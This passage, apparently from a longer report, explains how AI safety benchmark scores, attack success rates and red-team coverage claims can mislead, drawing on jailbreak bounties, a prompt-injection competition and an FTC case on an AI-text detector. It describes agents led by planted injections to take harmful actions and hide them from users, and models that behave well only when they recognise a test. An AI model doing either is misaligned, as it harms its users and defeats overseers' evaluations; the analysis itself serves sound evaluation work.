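Suppose 90% of a suite's prompts are familiar to a model (m = 0.9) and it passes all of them. A model that passes 80% of unfamiliar prompts then scores 98% on the suite, and one that passes 95% scores 99.5%, so a 15-point difference on unfamiliar prompts becomes a 1.5-point difference on the suite. This can happen without cheating, because public prompts spread across the web and into training data, and safety teams naturally train on the kinds of request that people test.

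*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeating the same test is not enough for a fair comparison. For example, if a developer adds a benchmark to a new model's training data, no one can use the benchmark to compare that model with its predecessor, even though the prompts and scoring rules are unchanged.

Testing a model on new prompts can show how much of its score comes from having learned the old ones. When GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that test material had appeared in the training data, and built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Because ExploitBench measures a dangerous skill, contamination would make the model look more dangerous than it is, whereas in a safety suite it would make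 the model look safer.

Replacing a saturated test suite with a harder one biases the comparison against an older model if the new prompts come from that model's failures. Suppose two models each fail on 100 of the same 1,000 prompts, with 50 failures in common. Both score 90% on the original suite, but on a new suite built from the older model's 100 failures, the older model scores 0% and the newer one scores 50%.

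OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) that attacker programs had generated to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI says it expected those models to score lower. Half of the prompts came from an attacker program that OpenAI had kept out of training, which tests whether Astra's training carries over to unfamiliar attacks. Astra still had an advantage on that half, because those prompts were also generated to defeat the earlier models. Astra's lead in separate tests, where attackers adapted to each reply, is better evidence of improvement. OpenAI also cautions that readers generally should not compare scores across its system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change from one to the next.

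### Grades that depend on another system

The AILuminate safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has more than 24,000 prompts per language, divided between a public practice set and a private official set. MLCommons hides the official prompts to make them harder to train on, but this also means readers can't check their content and have to rely on MLCommons for it.

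AILuminate reports grades instead of bare percentages. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe the version of this grading that they applied to jailbreaks. They divide a system's rate of violating responses by the rate of a fixed reference system:

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Violating rate of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's rate |
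| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more |

Every grade except "Excellent" depends on the violating rate of a reference system. A model with a violating rate of 6% would get "Very Good" if the reference rate were 15%, "Good" if it were 6%, "Fair" if it were 3% and "Poor" if it were 2%. In the jailbreak benchmark, the reference is whichever of the three smaller systems (31 billion parameters or fewer) came second on the unaltered prompts. Two other systems dropped out when a hosting company changed its service, and the reference could have been different if a different set of systems had finished.

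The benchmark, released in October 2026, compares a model's responses to the same request with and without a jailbreak. The researchers chose 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, and sent them to eight openly available models. They then sent versions altered by known jailbreaks and scored both sets of responses with the same judge. Because the request, the model and the judge stay the same, the difference in scores measures the effect of the alteration. Across all eight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons calls this difference the resilience gap, and here it was 7.57 percentage points.

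That average combines very different results. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies a mean of around zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may have recognized the jailbreaks, but they may also have failed to understand the altered requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their answers. The overall gap depends on the proportion of small models tested. It was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the fall as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

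The effect also varied with the subject. Under attack, unsafe responses rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. The models were 13 times as likely to fail on sexual content as on violent crimes when the requests were unaltered, but the two rates were almost equal under attack. A ranking of hazards based on unaltered requests would not have predicted the results under attack. But the violent-crime baseline is only three unsafe responses out of 192, so its exact value is very uncertain.

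Even the 11.08% depends on how the researchers picked the requests. They started with about 12,000 public practice prompts and kept those that had produced unsafe responses from at least two of 12 trial systems. They favoured those that most systems handled safely, and two reviewers then chose the clearest and easiest to transform. This makes the requests useful for showing the effect of a jailbreak, but the baseline doesn't estimate the failure rate on AILuminate as a whole.

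### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft point out that an attack success rate is usually the share of attack goals achieved, although the name suggests the share of attacks that work. A goal is a harmful request that the attacker wants the model to fulfil, and the attacker may get many attempts at each one.

They treat the rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. Three things define that probability:

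- the goal distribution, which is the population of harmful requests that the tester cares about
- the success criteria, which determine whether a response really counts as harmful
- the conditions, which include the attacker's resources, knowledge and constraints

A test can only approximate the goal distribution and the success criteria. It uses a list of prompts to represent the goals and a judge to apply the criteria, often imperfectly. The probability that the test estimates also depends on how the tester combines several attempts into one success or failure.

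Comparing two attack success rates can show which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, if the comparison meets two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A medical researcher would not compare three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, even in a large trial. The second, measurement validity, is that the prompts and the judge measure those probabilities accurately.

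Using the same procedure on both sides of a comparison does not guarantee that either requirement is met, and it isn't always necessary. To compare toxic speech in English and French, for example, testers need one definition of toxicity but different tests for the two languages.

### When the "harmful" prompts are harmless

Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had published in 2024 for a large comparison of jailbreaks. Each prompt was supposed to ask for something that violates AI companies' usage policies. Even without a jailbreak, Llama 2 7B Chat complied 31% of the time overall and Vicuna 7B 52%, and the rate reached 80% to 94% in some categories. Both models were released in 2023.

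The models looked very unsafe on a test in which many of the prompts were harmless. One prompt in the adult-content category asked how subscriptions to adult websites work, and another asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The Microsoft researchers also checked all ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy at the time. Answering would clearly have violated the policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and concluded that the models were failing to follow an explicit ban.

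The same problem can affect a current test. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on OpenAI's difficult prompts about hate, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score was caused by requests for translations of hateful text, which its policies allow.

Scores for different kinds of harm are also hard to compare within one test suite, because the prompts are rarely equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. A higher failure rate for fraud than for weapons may only show that the fraud prompts were harder to refuse.

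### One attempt or hundreds

Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for a leading rival jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two figures measure different things. For the new method, the testers generated 392 responses to each request, sampling eight times under each of 49 settings, and scored the most promising one, but they generated only one response per request for the rival.

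If each response independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response is 1% for one attempt and 98% for 392 attempts. Comparing 0.89 with 0.31 therefore does not show which method is more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2 again with 100 of the original requests to see how much the extra attempts mattered, generating 49 responses to each request under each setting. The success rate for one response stayed near 20% under most settings, while the rate for the best of 49 varied widely. This is possible because different spreads of risk across requests can produce the same average. If 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate is 20% for both one attempt and the best of 49. If every request has a 20% chance on each attempt, the rate for one attempt is still 20%, but the best of 49 almost always succeeds.

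They also sent the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak. Taking the best of 50 responses gave a success rate of 83%, compared with the 31% that Chu and colleagues had reported for one response. The best jailbreak Chu and colleagues tested had reached 88%. The judges and settings differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that repetition alone could account for much of the jailbreak's apparent success.

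Changing the number of responses allowed per request can also reverse a ranking of attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on Vicuna 7B. One attack led by 32 points when it could use up to 25 responses per request and the other could use only one. When both could use up to five, it trailed by 50 points. The researchers had also simplified that attack's search, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

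The right number of attempts depends on the purpose of the test. One response is reasonable for a user who asks once, but an attacker with a free account can ask hundreds of times. For its tests with adaptive attackers, OpenAI plots GPT-6 Astra's success against the number of attempts, and counts the model as successful only if it stays safe in all of them. Readers can then look up the result for the number of attempts they expect an attacker to make.

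### The same responses under different judges

A judge makes two kinds of error. It can miss harmful responses, and it can flag harmless ones. If α is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags, then the expected score for one attempt is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

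Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe systems can get different scores from the same judge. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of harmful responses from the first system and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The judge's errors therefore lower the first system's score below the true rate of 0.50 and raise the second's above it.

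Real judges can disagree by more than this. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an attack on two Claude models from that year. With a judge based on fixed rules, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which makes Sonnet look safer instead of Haiku.

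Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, both from 2023, and Qwen3 8B, from 2025, using 50 requests from AdvBench. They scored the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack. A classifier trained on human preferences assigns a risk score. A larger Qwen3 model checks whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

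For one type of attack, the success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read 50 of the responses that the classifier's selection step had chosen, and found that 31 only put the request back into English. Those 31 contained neither a refusal phrase nor any help. For another attack, the classifier was stricter than the Qwen3 judge, with a success rate of zero compared with 37.3%. Some attacks produced several responses per request, and the three methods chose among them differently, so these gaps include the effect of that choice.

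In a separate experiment, Llama 2 received the 50 requests without any jailbreak and generated 100 responses to each. The success rate was 100% with keyword matching and 50% with the Qwen3 judge. In the main test, the same unaltered requests had scored 0% with both. More attempts give the model more chances to respond harmfully and the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. Some of the responses were also incoherent or unrelated to the request. Still, the Qwen3 result suggests that one refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse every time.

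A language model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) of Qualcomm measured the effect by requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. Attack success rates fell by 12 to 24 points, but the drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts. Under the ten-verdict rule, changing only the judge's randomness setting lowered one attack's success rate from 86% to 32%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, which suggests that this kind of noise may affect rankings less than scores, but the evaluation set had only ten prompts, too few to settle the question.

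A judge's measured error rates depend on the responses used to test it. On a sample labelled by humans, the judge in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark missed 16.4% of violating responses and flagged 37.9% of acceptable ones. If it made errors at those rates throughout the benchmark, the formula above would give every group of responses an expected score of at least 37.9%, even a group with no violating responses. The actual scores were 11.08% and 18.65%. The judge must therefore have a lower false alarm rate on the full benchmark than on the sample, perhaps because the benchmark contains a larger share of plain refusals, which are easy to recognize. So readers can't correct the published scores by applying the published error rates.

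### Which changes move scores most

In percentage points, the largest movements come from the scoring method and the number of attempts:

| What changed | Scores | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring method, for one type of attack | 96.0% or 2.7% attack success | Three small models, 2023 to 2025 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Unaltered requests, main test or 100 responses each | 0% or 50% attack success (Qwen3 judge) | Llama 2 7B, 2023 | Nguyen and colleagues |
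| Difficult conversations or ordinary traffic | 17.8% or 0.056% harassment violations | GPT-5.5, 2026 | OpenAI |
| Plain requests or jailbreaks, for violent crimes | 1.56% or 16.67% unsafe | Eight open models | Maple and colleagues |
| Short or elaborate harmless requests | 0.04% or 8.50% refused | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Anthropic |
| Korean or English | 2.91% or 1.40% harmful | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Anthropic |
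| Explicit or less explicit harmful requests | 1.00% or 1.38% harmful | Claude Haiku 4.5, 2025 | Anthropic |

The table's order is less certain than it looks because the rows come from different models. Most of the evidence on judges and repeated attempts comes from small models, several of them from 2023, whose responses are often partly compliant or incoherent. Judges have less to disagree about when a current model nearly always refuses clearly. The small effects of language and wording come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, which fail so rarely that even a large relative change amounts to a point or two.

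The changes rank differently when compared by ratio. Moving from ordinary traffic to difficult conversations multiplied GPT-5.5's harassment rate by more than 300, while changing the scoring method in the top row multiplied the attack success rate by about 36. The ratio matters more for a service with millions of users, because it determines how many people receive a harmful reply. To find out which change matters most for a current model, testers would have to vary the prompts, language, judge and number of attempts on that same model.

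## What does a claim of red-team coverage count, and what does it miss?

Red-team results can support two different claims. One is that the system can fail, which a single reproduced failure proves, however much was left untested. The other is that little remains to be found. This is a coverage claim, meaning a claim that testing reached some share of the risks, attack types or conditions that matter, and it needs a denominator, the total number of them. "Our red team found nothing serious in 3,000 hours" sounds like a coverage claim, but nobody knows how many hours a complete search would take.

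### What each denominator leaves out

| What testers count | What 100% would mean | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Nothing, since no search has a known full length | How skilled the testers were, and how often they repeated the same ideas |
| Testers | Everyone who might attack the system took part | People with more skill, time or motive than the volunteers |
| Attempts | Testers tried every possible input | Almost all inputs, because the possible ones are practically endless |
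| Risk categories | Every category on a list got at least one test | Depth within each category, and risks missing from the list |
| Attack families | Testers tried every known type of attack | New types, and combinations of old ones |
| Languages | Testers used every language that users write in | Mixed languages, slang, and requests that a translator would not produce |
| Level of access | Testers had every kind of access an attacker could get | Access that attackers gain later, for example by stealing the model |

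In practice, only the last four counts can reach 100%, because they are measured against a list someone wrote. Testing can cover every item on a list and still include very few cases for some of them. *SIR* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that operate a computer, covers seven categories of harm with 50 cases, but three of the categories contain only two to four cases each. In those categories, one different outcome would change the success rate by 25 to 50 percentage points.

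Red-team results also depend on which attack families were run. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) sorted its attacks into four families but ran only two at full scale against all three target models, so only those two can be compared across the models. The strongest family differed between targets, so leaving out a family could hide one model's worst weakness but hardly matter for another. Pooling the families doesn't solve this, because one family accounted for about 50,000 attempts against each of two models and almost never succeeded, which would pull any overall rate towards zero.

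### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's red-team programme for a new safeguard, a pair of classifiers that block harmful material in a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which the programme defined as one method that obtained detailed answers to all ten questions in a set about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part over two months, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

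Anthropic's summary reports more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming. The paper's mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers calibrated the estimate on participants' self-reported hours and warn that it may therefore be too high. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat website, so its red-teaming results are weak evidence about any version that people could use.

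In February 2025 Anthropic ran a seven-day public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, with more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

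If the challenge had closed after five days, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that nobody had got through. The challenge took fewer hours than the mean estimate for the bounty, yet its participants found what the bounty participants had not. But the people, the questions and the rules were all different, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. For example, participants in the challenge had an automatic grader to check their answers, and Anthropic notes that a real attacker would not.

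A later programme is easier to interpret. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested several newer versions of the safeguard with the same general method. Participants made 569,000 queries against one of them, a two-stage system, and found five high-risk weaknesses but no universal jailbreak. According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The safeguard was the same, so the difference came from who was testing and how. For the production version that followed, the paper reports an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, about 198,000 attempts, one high-risk weakness and no universal jailbreak. Since the bounty missed universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, it would be unwise to assume that outside experts would find none in the production version.

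Coverage also depends on what counts as a failure. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the 2025 bounty was for a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed gaps. The results partly support him. Four reports answered even the most resistant question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and more than 30 did so for the easiest. Sharma and colleagues reply that many of these answers exploited the grading scheme and would help an attacker less than their scores suggest.

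Later claims about Anthropic's models use different units. In June 2026 SecurityWeek reported that a bounty of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak for the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic instead reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Breadth is one of four factors in Anthropic's published draft severity scale for cybersecurity. The others are how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how easily it can become a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. In one of the company's examples, a jailbreak makes a model find a famous software flaw. The rating is high while no other tool can find the flaw and drops to zero once every scanner detects it, even though the model does the same thing in both cases. A count of critical jailbreaks can therefore fall without any improvement in the model.

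Some testers avoid the problem of the missing denominator by reporting how much effort the first serious failure took. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but Computer Weekly reports that the time its testers needed rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, measures cost instead. Testers broke two of the four models for under $300 each and did not break the other two. These figures show how much time or money an attack took without implying that the search was complete. For a model that testers did not break, the useful figure is how much they spent before they stopped.

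### One competition, several failure rates

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan ran with AISI and several AI companies. Participants planted prompt injections in emails, web pages and code to try to make AI agents take a harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's reply to its user also had to conceal what had happened. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. They submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

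The gap between models also depends on whether successes are counted per attempt or per scenario. About 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, but the successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition. Attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5% of the time, with successes in all 37 scenarios. Gemini was therefore 17 times as vulnerable per attempt but less than three times as vulnerable per scenario. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports both measures for an automated attacker. In areas such as cybersecurity and influence operations, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios.

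The number of participants overstates how varied the search was. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. The most widely successful attack template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and one person contributed all 63 versions of it. Without that person, the competition would still have had 463 participants and seemed just as thorough, but it would have lacked those 63 versions.

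Attacks collected from weak models were also a poor test of strong ones. When the researchers reran a sample of successful attacks on other models, none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other competition models 44% to 81% of the time. A developer who tested a strong model only with attacks from a weaker one could get a perfect score even if other attacks would break the model.

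The prize fund was $40,000, which may be far less than a successful attack is worth to a criminal. Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A larger prize may attract different people and keep them trying for longer, so results from the two contests could differ even on the same model.

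### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Software engineers can measure coverage as a share of a known total. Code coverage is the share of a program's statements that run in at least one test. Low coverage is a useful warning because it means that many statements haven't been tested. High coverage is much less informative, because a statement that works in one test can still fail on other inputs. For example, if a function only divides one number by another, a single test with a divisor of 2 gives 100% coverage, but the function still fails when the divisor is 0.

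*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) states the usual expectation that covering more statements makes tests more likely to find a fault. Larger sets of tests tend to cover more code and find more faults, so size alone could produce much of this relationship. Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes checked this in 2014 with 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs. Among sets with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and the share of artificial faults found was only low to moderate.

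Code coverage is even less informative for a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code and the learned behaviour is stored in the network's numerical parameters. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (its basic computing units) that at least one test input activates, meaning that it raises the neuron's output above a chosen threshold. The 10,000 test digits in MNIST activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that even a large test set can leave much of a network untested.

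*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) disputes the value of neuron coverage. It cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons, and its own researchers found unusual misbehaviour that full coverage had not revealed. The two sets of figures are compatible, because the percentage depends on the network, the inputs and the threshold. But a measure that 25 random inputs can satisfy is of little use as a standard of thoroughness.

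Researchers have also proposed finer measures, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several. One divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced in training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. This makes 100% harder to achieve, but a higher score is useful only if it correlates with finding more faults or with a more robust network. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title. A checklist of risk categories needs the same kind of evidence, because a tester can cover every category without trying anything that would expose a fault.

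### Estimating what the testers have not found

A red team that sorts its failures into types can use its own records to estimate how many new ones to expect. *STADS* (2018) borrows the method from ecology, where biologists ask how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they have not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, is

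chance that the next attempt shows a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ attempts

If testers make 2,000 attempts and see 12 types of failure exactly once each, the estimated chance that the next attempt will reveal a new type is 12/2,000, or 0.6%. At that rate, they would need about 167 more attempts, on average, to find one. The estimate comes from treating each attempt in turn as if it were the latest. An attempt would have revealed a new type only if none of the other 1,999 had produced that type, which is true of 12 of the 2,000.

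The method can be useful even when testers have found no failures. If they sort all of the system's responses into types, a failure would be a new type. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimate then gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. With 12 harmless types each seen once in 2,000 attempts, the bound is about 0.6%. That is looser than the 0.15% from the zero-failure formula, so sorting the responses doesn't improve on counting them in this case.

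The estimate depends on how the testers define a type. If they merged the 12 rare types into four broader ones, with three examples each, no type would appear exactly once, and the estimate would drop to zero. Repeating an attack to confirm a discovery also lowers the estimate, because the new type then no longer appears exactly once. Testers therefore need to define the types in advance and leave confirmation runs out of the record. Even then, the estimate doesn't measure how serious the next type will be.

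Most importantly, the 0.6% applies only to another attempt by the same testers using the same methods. The experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system used other methods, so nobody could have estimated their chance of success from the bounty's records.

The count of successful attacks in the prompt-injection competition also doesn't show whether many weaknesses remained to be found. Successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off, but participants could reuse an attack that worked. The steady rise shows that the success rate held up, and it would look the same if participants had stopped finding new kinds of attack halfway through.

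### What a clean campaign is worth

Suppose a red team finds nothing at all. Kaur measures how much this null result should change a reader's mind by comparing two rates. If a procedure finds the fault in a share q₁ of faulty systems, and reports it in a share q₀ of acceptable ones, then one null result provides

log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)] bits

of evidence that the system is acceptable. Each bit doubles the odds. With q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 10%, a null result occurs in 10% of faulty systems and 90% of acceptable ones. It is nine times as likely if the system is acceptable, and log₂ 9 is 3.17. A reader who began with even odds should now think there is a 10% chance that the system is faulty.

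The first three rows below use Kaur's illustrative rates, and the last applies the same formula to a weak procedure:

| Reports a fault in faulty systems | Reports a fault in acceptable systems | Odds from one null result | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 3.17 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 10% | 1.1 to 1 | 0.17 |

The first three procedures find faults in faulty systems equally often, so reporting only their success rates would make them look equally informative. But the third provides no evidence, because it reports faults just as often in acceptable systems. A good procedure can also replace a lot of routine testing. A fixed test suite used to distinguish a 0.1% harm rate from a 0.05% one would need about 4,400 prompts to match the 3.17 bits from one campaign.

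To measure q₁, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the fault. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a report of no findings reflects a safe system or an incompetent red team. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their testers find the fault. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires systems known to be acceptable, but testers who can put an upper limit on q₀ can still calculate the minimum strength of the evidence a null result provides.

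In Anthropic's 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues ran something close to a positive control. They reran a random tenth of the bounty's queries on a model without safety training, and only about 16% produced harmful answers. With both classifiers in place, the rate was 0.5%. The researchers think the 16% is low because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. About five in six of the sampled queries failed even against a model with no defences, so the raw number of queries greatly overstates how hard the bounty tested the classifiers.

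The follow-up programmes give a little more information about q₁. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants found four universal jailbreaks in an older version of the safeguard, after an average of 27 hours, and one in another version, after 100 hours. The bounty method can therefore find such faults, but it missed the ones in the two-stage system. Three systems are too few to estimate a rate. We also know about the faults in two of them only because the bounty found them, so the method may look better than it is.

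### Why an adaptive campaign counts as one trial

Kaur counts 100 probes by one expert as a single trial if the expert chooses each probe based on the last response, because the probes then depend on one another. If the expert starts with a wrong idea about the system, all 100 may fail for the same reason. A second trial needs a different person or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

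Two independent null results from the procedure in the first row of the table give odds of 81 to 1. If a developer treated the 100 probes in a single expert's campaign as 100 independent trials of that quality, the odds would come to about 10⁹⁵ to 1. If each active participant counts as one trial, the 2025 bounty amounts to at most 183 trials, and fewer if participants shared ideas. Many of those trials were probably weak, because the average participant was less likely to find a fault than the best one.

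### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

The forecasts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* rely on each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response shows the harmful behaviour.

The method assumes that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. In an invented example, p is 0.1% for one query in 100 and 1% for one in 1,000, so −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, two-thirds of its value. Multiplying by two-thirds again gives 3.07 for one query in 10,000, so p is 4.6%. For one query in 100,000, p is 13%. A developer who has tested only 1,000 queries can therefore expect that a service receiving 100,000 will get one query that produces the harmful behaviour about one time in eight.

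The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote the requests, and the researchers used small samples to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be in much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. About a third of the method's forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, while a simpler statistical method forecast too low 72% of the time.

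The main weakness is that each forecast depends on the ten riskiest queries in the sample, so one unusual query can change it considerably. The small and large samples also came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's responses. The results are therefore good evidence only for extrapolating from hundreds of queries to tens of thousands of the same kind.

Developers also want to see what a rare failure looks like before it happens in use. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of generating realistic examples of rare behaviours. None of the earlier training methods it tested did better than a simple baseline. The baseline samples responses until the behaviour appears, then trains a model on those examples. For a very rare behaviour, even the first few examples could take an enormous number of responses to collect.

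### When the model recognizes the test

All of these estimates assume that a system behaves the same under test as in use, but language models don't always do so. Kaur points out that positive controls can be misleading when a system recognizes that it is being tested. If the target recognizes the test but the reference system doesn't, the measured q₁ is too high, and a null result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

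Suppose a red-team procedure finds the fault in 90% of faulty systems that don't recognize the test, and raises a false alarm in 10% of acceptable ones. Now suppose a faulty system has a 50% chance of recognizing the test, and behaves perfectly if it does. The procedure then finds the fault in only 45% of faulty systems, and a campaign that reports no fault provides 0.71 bits of evidence that the system is acceptable, instead of 3.17.

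Repeating the campaign may not help. If the system recognizes either every campaign or none of them, a faulty system passes five in a row about 50% of the time, and an acceptable one passes all five 59% of the time. Five clean campaigns therefore favour the acceptable system by only 1.2 to 1, less than the 1.6 to 1 from a single campaign. A perfect record begins to look suspicious because an acceptable system has a 41% chance of raising at least one false alarm in five campaigns.

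Test recognition affects the other methods too. A Good–Turing estimate would describe only the types of failure that appear during testing, and a forecast would extrapolate from elicitation probabilities that are too low. Testers can make a positive control more realistic by using a reference system that recognizes tests about as often as the target does. But they would first have to know how often that is, and a model that recognizes a test may give no sign of it.

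## How does a result on one dataset become a claim about the whole system?

Testers usually reduce the outcomes of a test to a summary number and give that number a name. Someone then puts it in a report, an advertisement or a headline, and a reader uses it to make a decision. Different people often handle these steps, and any of them can leave out a condition that the person before them knew about. Even if nobody lies, a result on one dataset can end up reading like a fact about the whole system.

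### From a student project to "98.3% accuracy"

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, described such a case in its complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025). Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The company settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

Students in Norway built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and put "academic-detector" in its name. They tested it on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two, and published all the results online. At this stage, anyone could see which score belonged to which kind of text.

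Workado ran no tests of its own on the kinds of text its customers submitted. It took one number from the students' results, an accuracy of 98.3% on academic text, meaning the model correctly sorted that share of the texts into AI-written and human-written. The students' best accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5%.

Workado sold the model as the "AI Content Detector", without the word "academic". It said on its website that the tool could "predict with 98.3% accuracy whether your content is human or AI-generated". By writing "your content", Workado applied the score to whatever a customer planned to submit, and it promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday text. It also said the tool could detect writing by Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the students had trained it only on ChatGPT's.

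The 98.3% score was real, but Workado advertised it without the conditions it depended on. Workado also advertised that the detector was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia, which the FTC says was untrue. A customer who checked the website to see whether the tool suited everyday text would have found this false claim.

The last step was the customer's decision. For about a year, Workado charged $49 a month for unlimited use. The FTC warns that a detector's result can lead a school to accuse an honest student of cheating, or an editor to reject a journalist's article, but its complaint doesn't describe anyone this happened to.

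### The FTC's own summary

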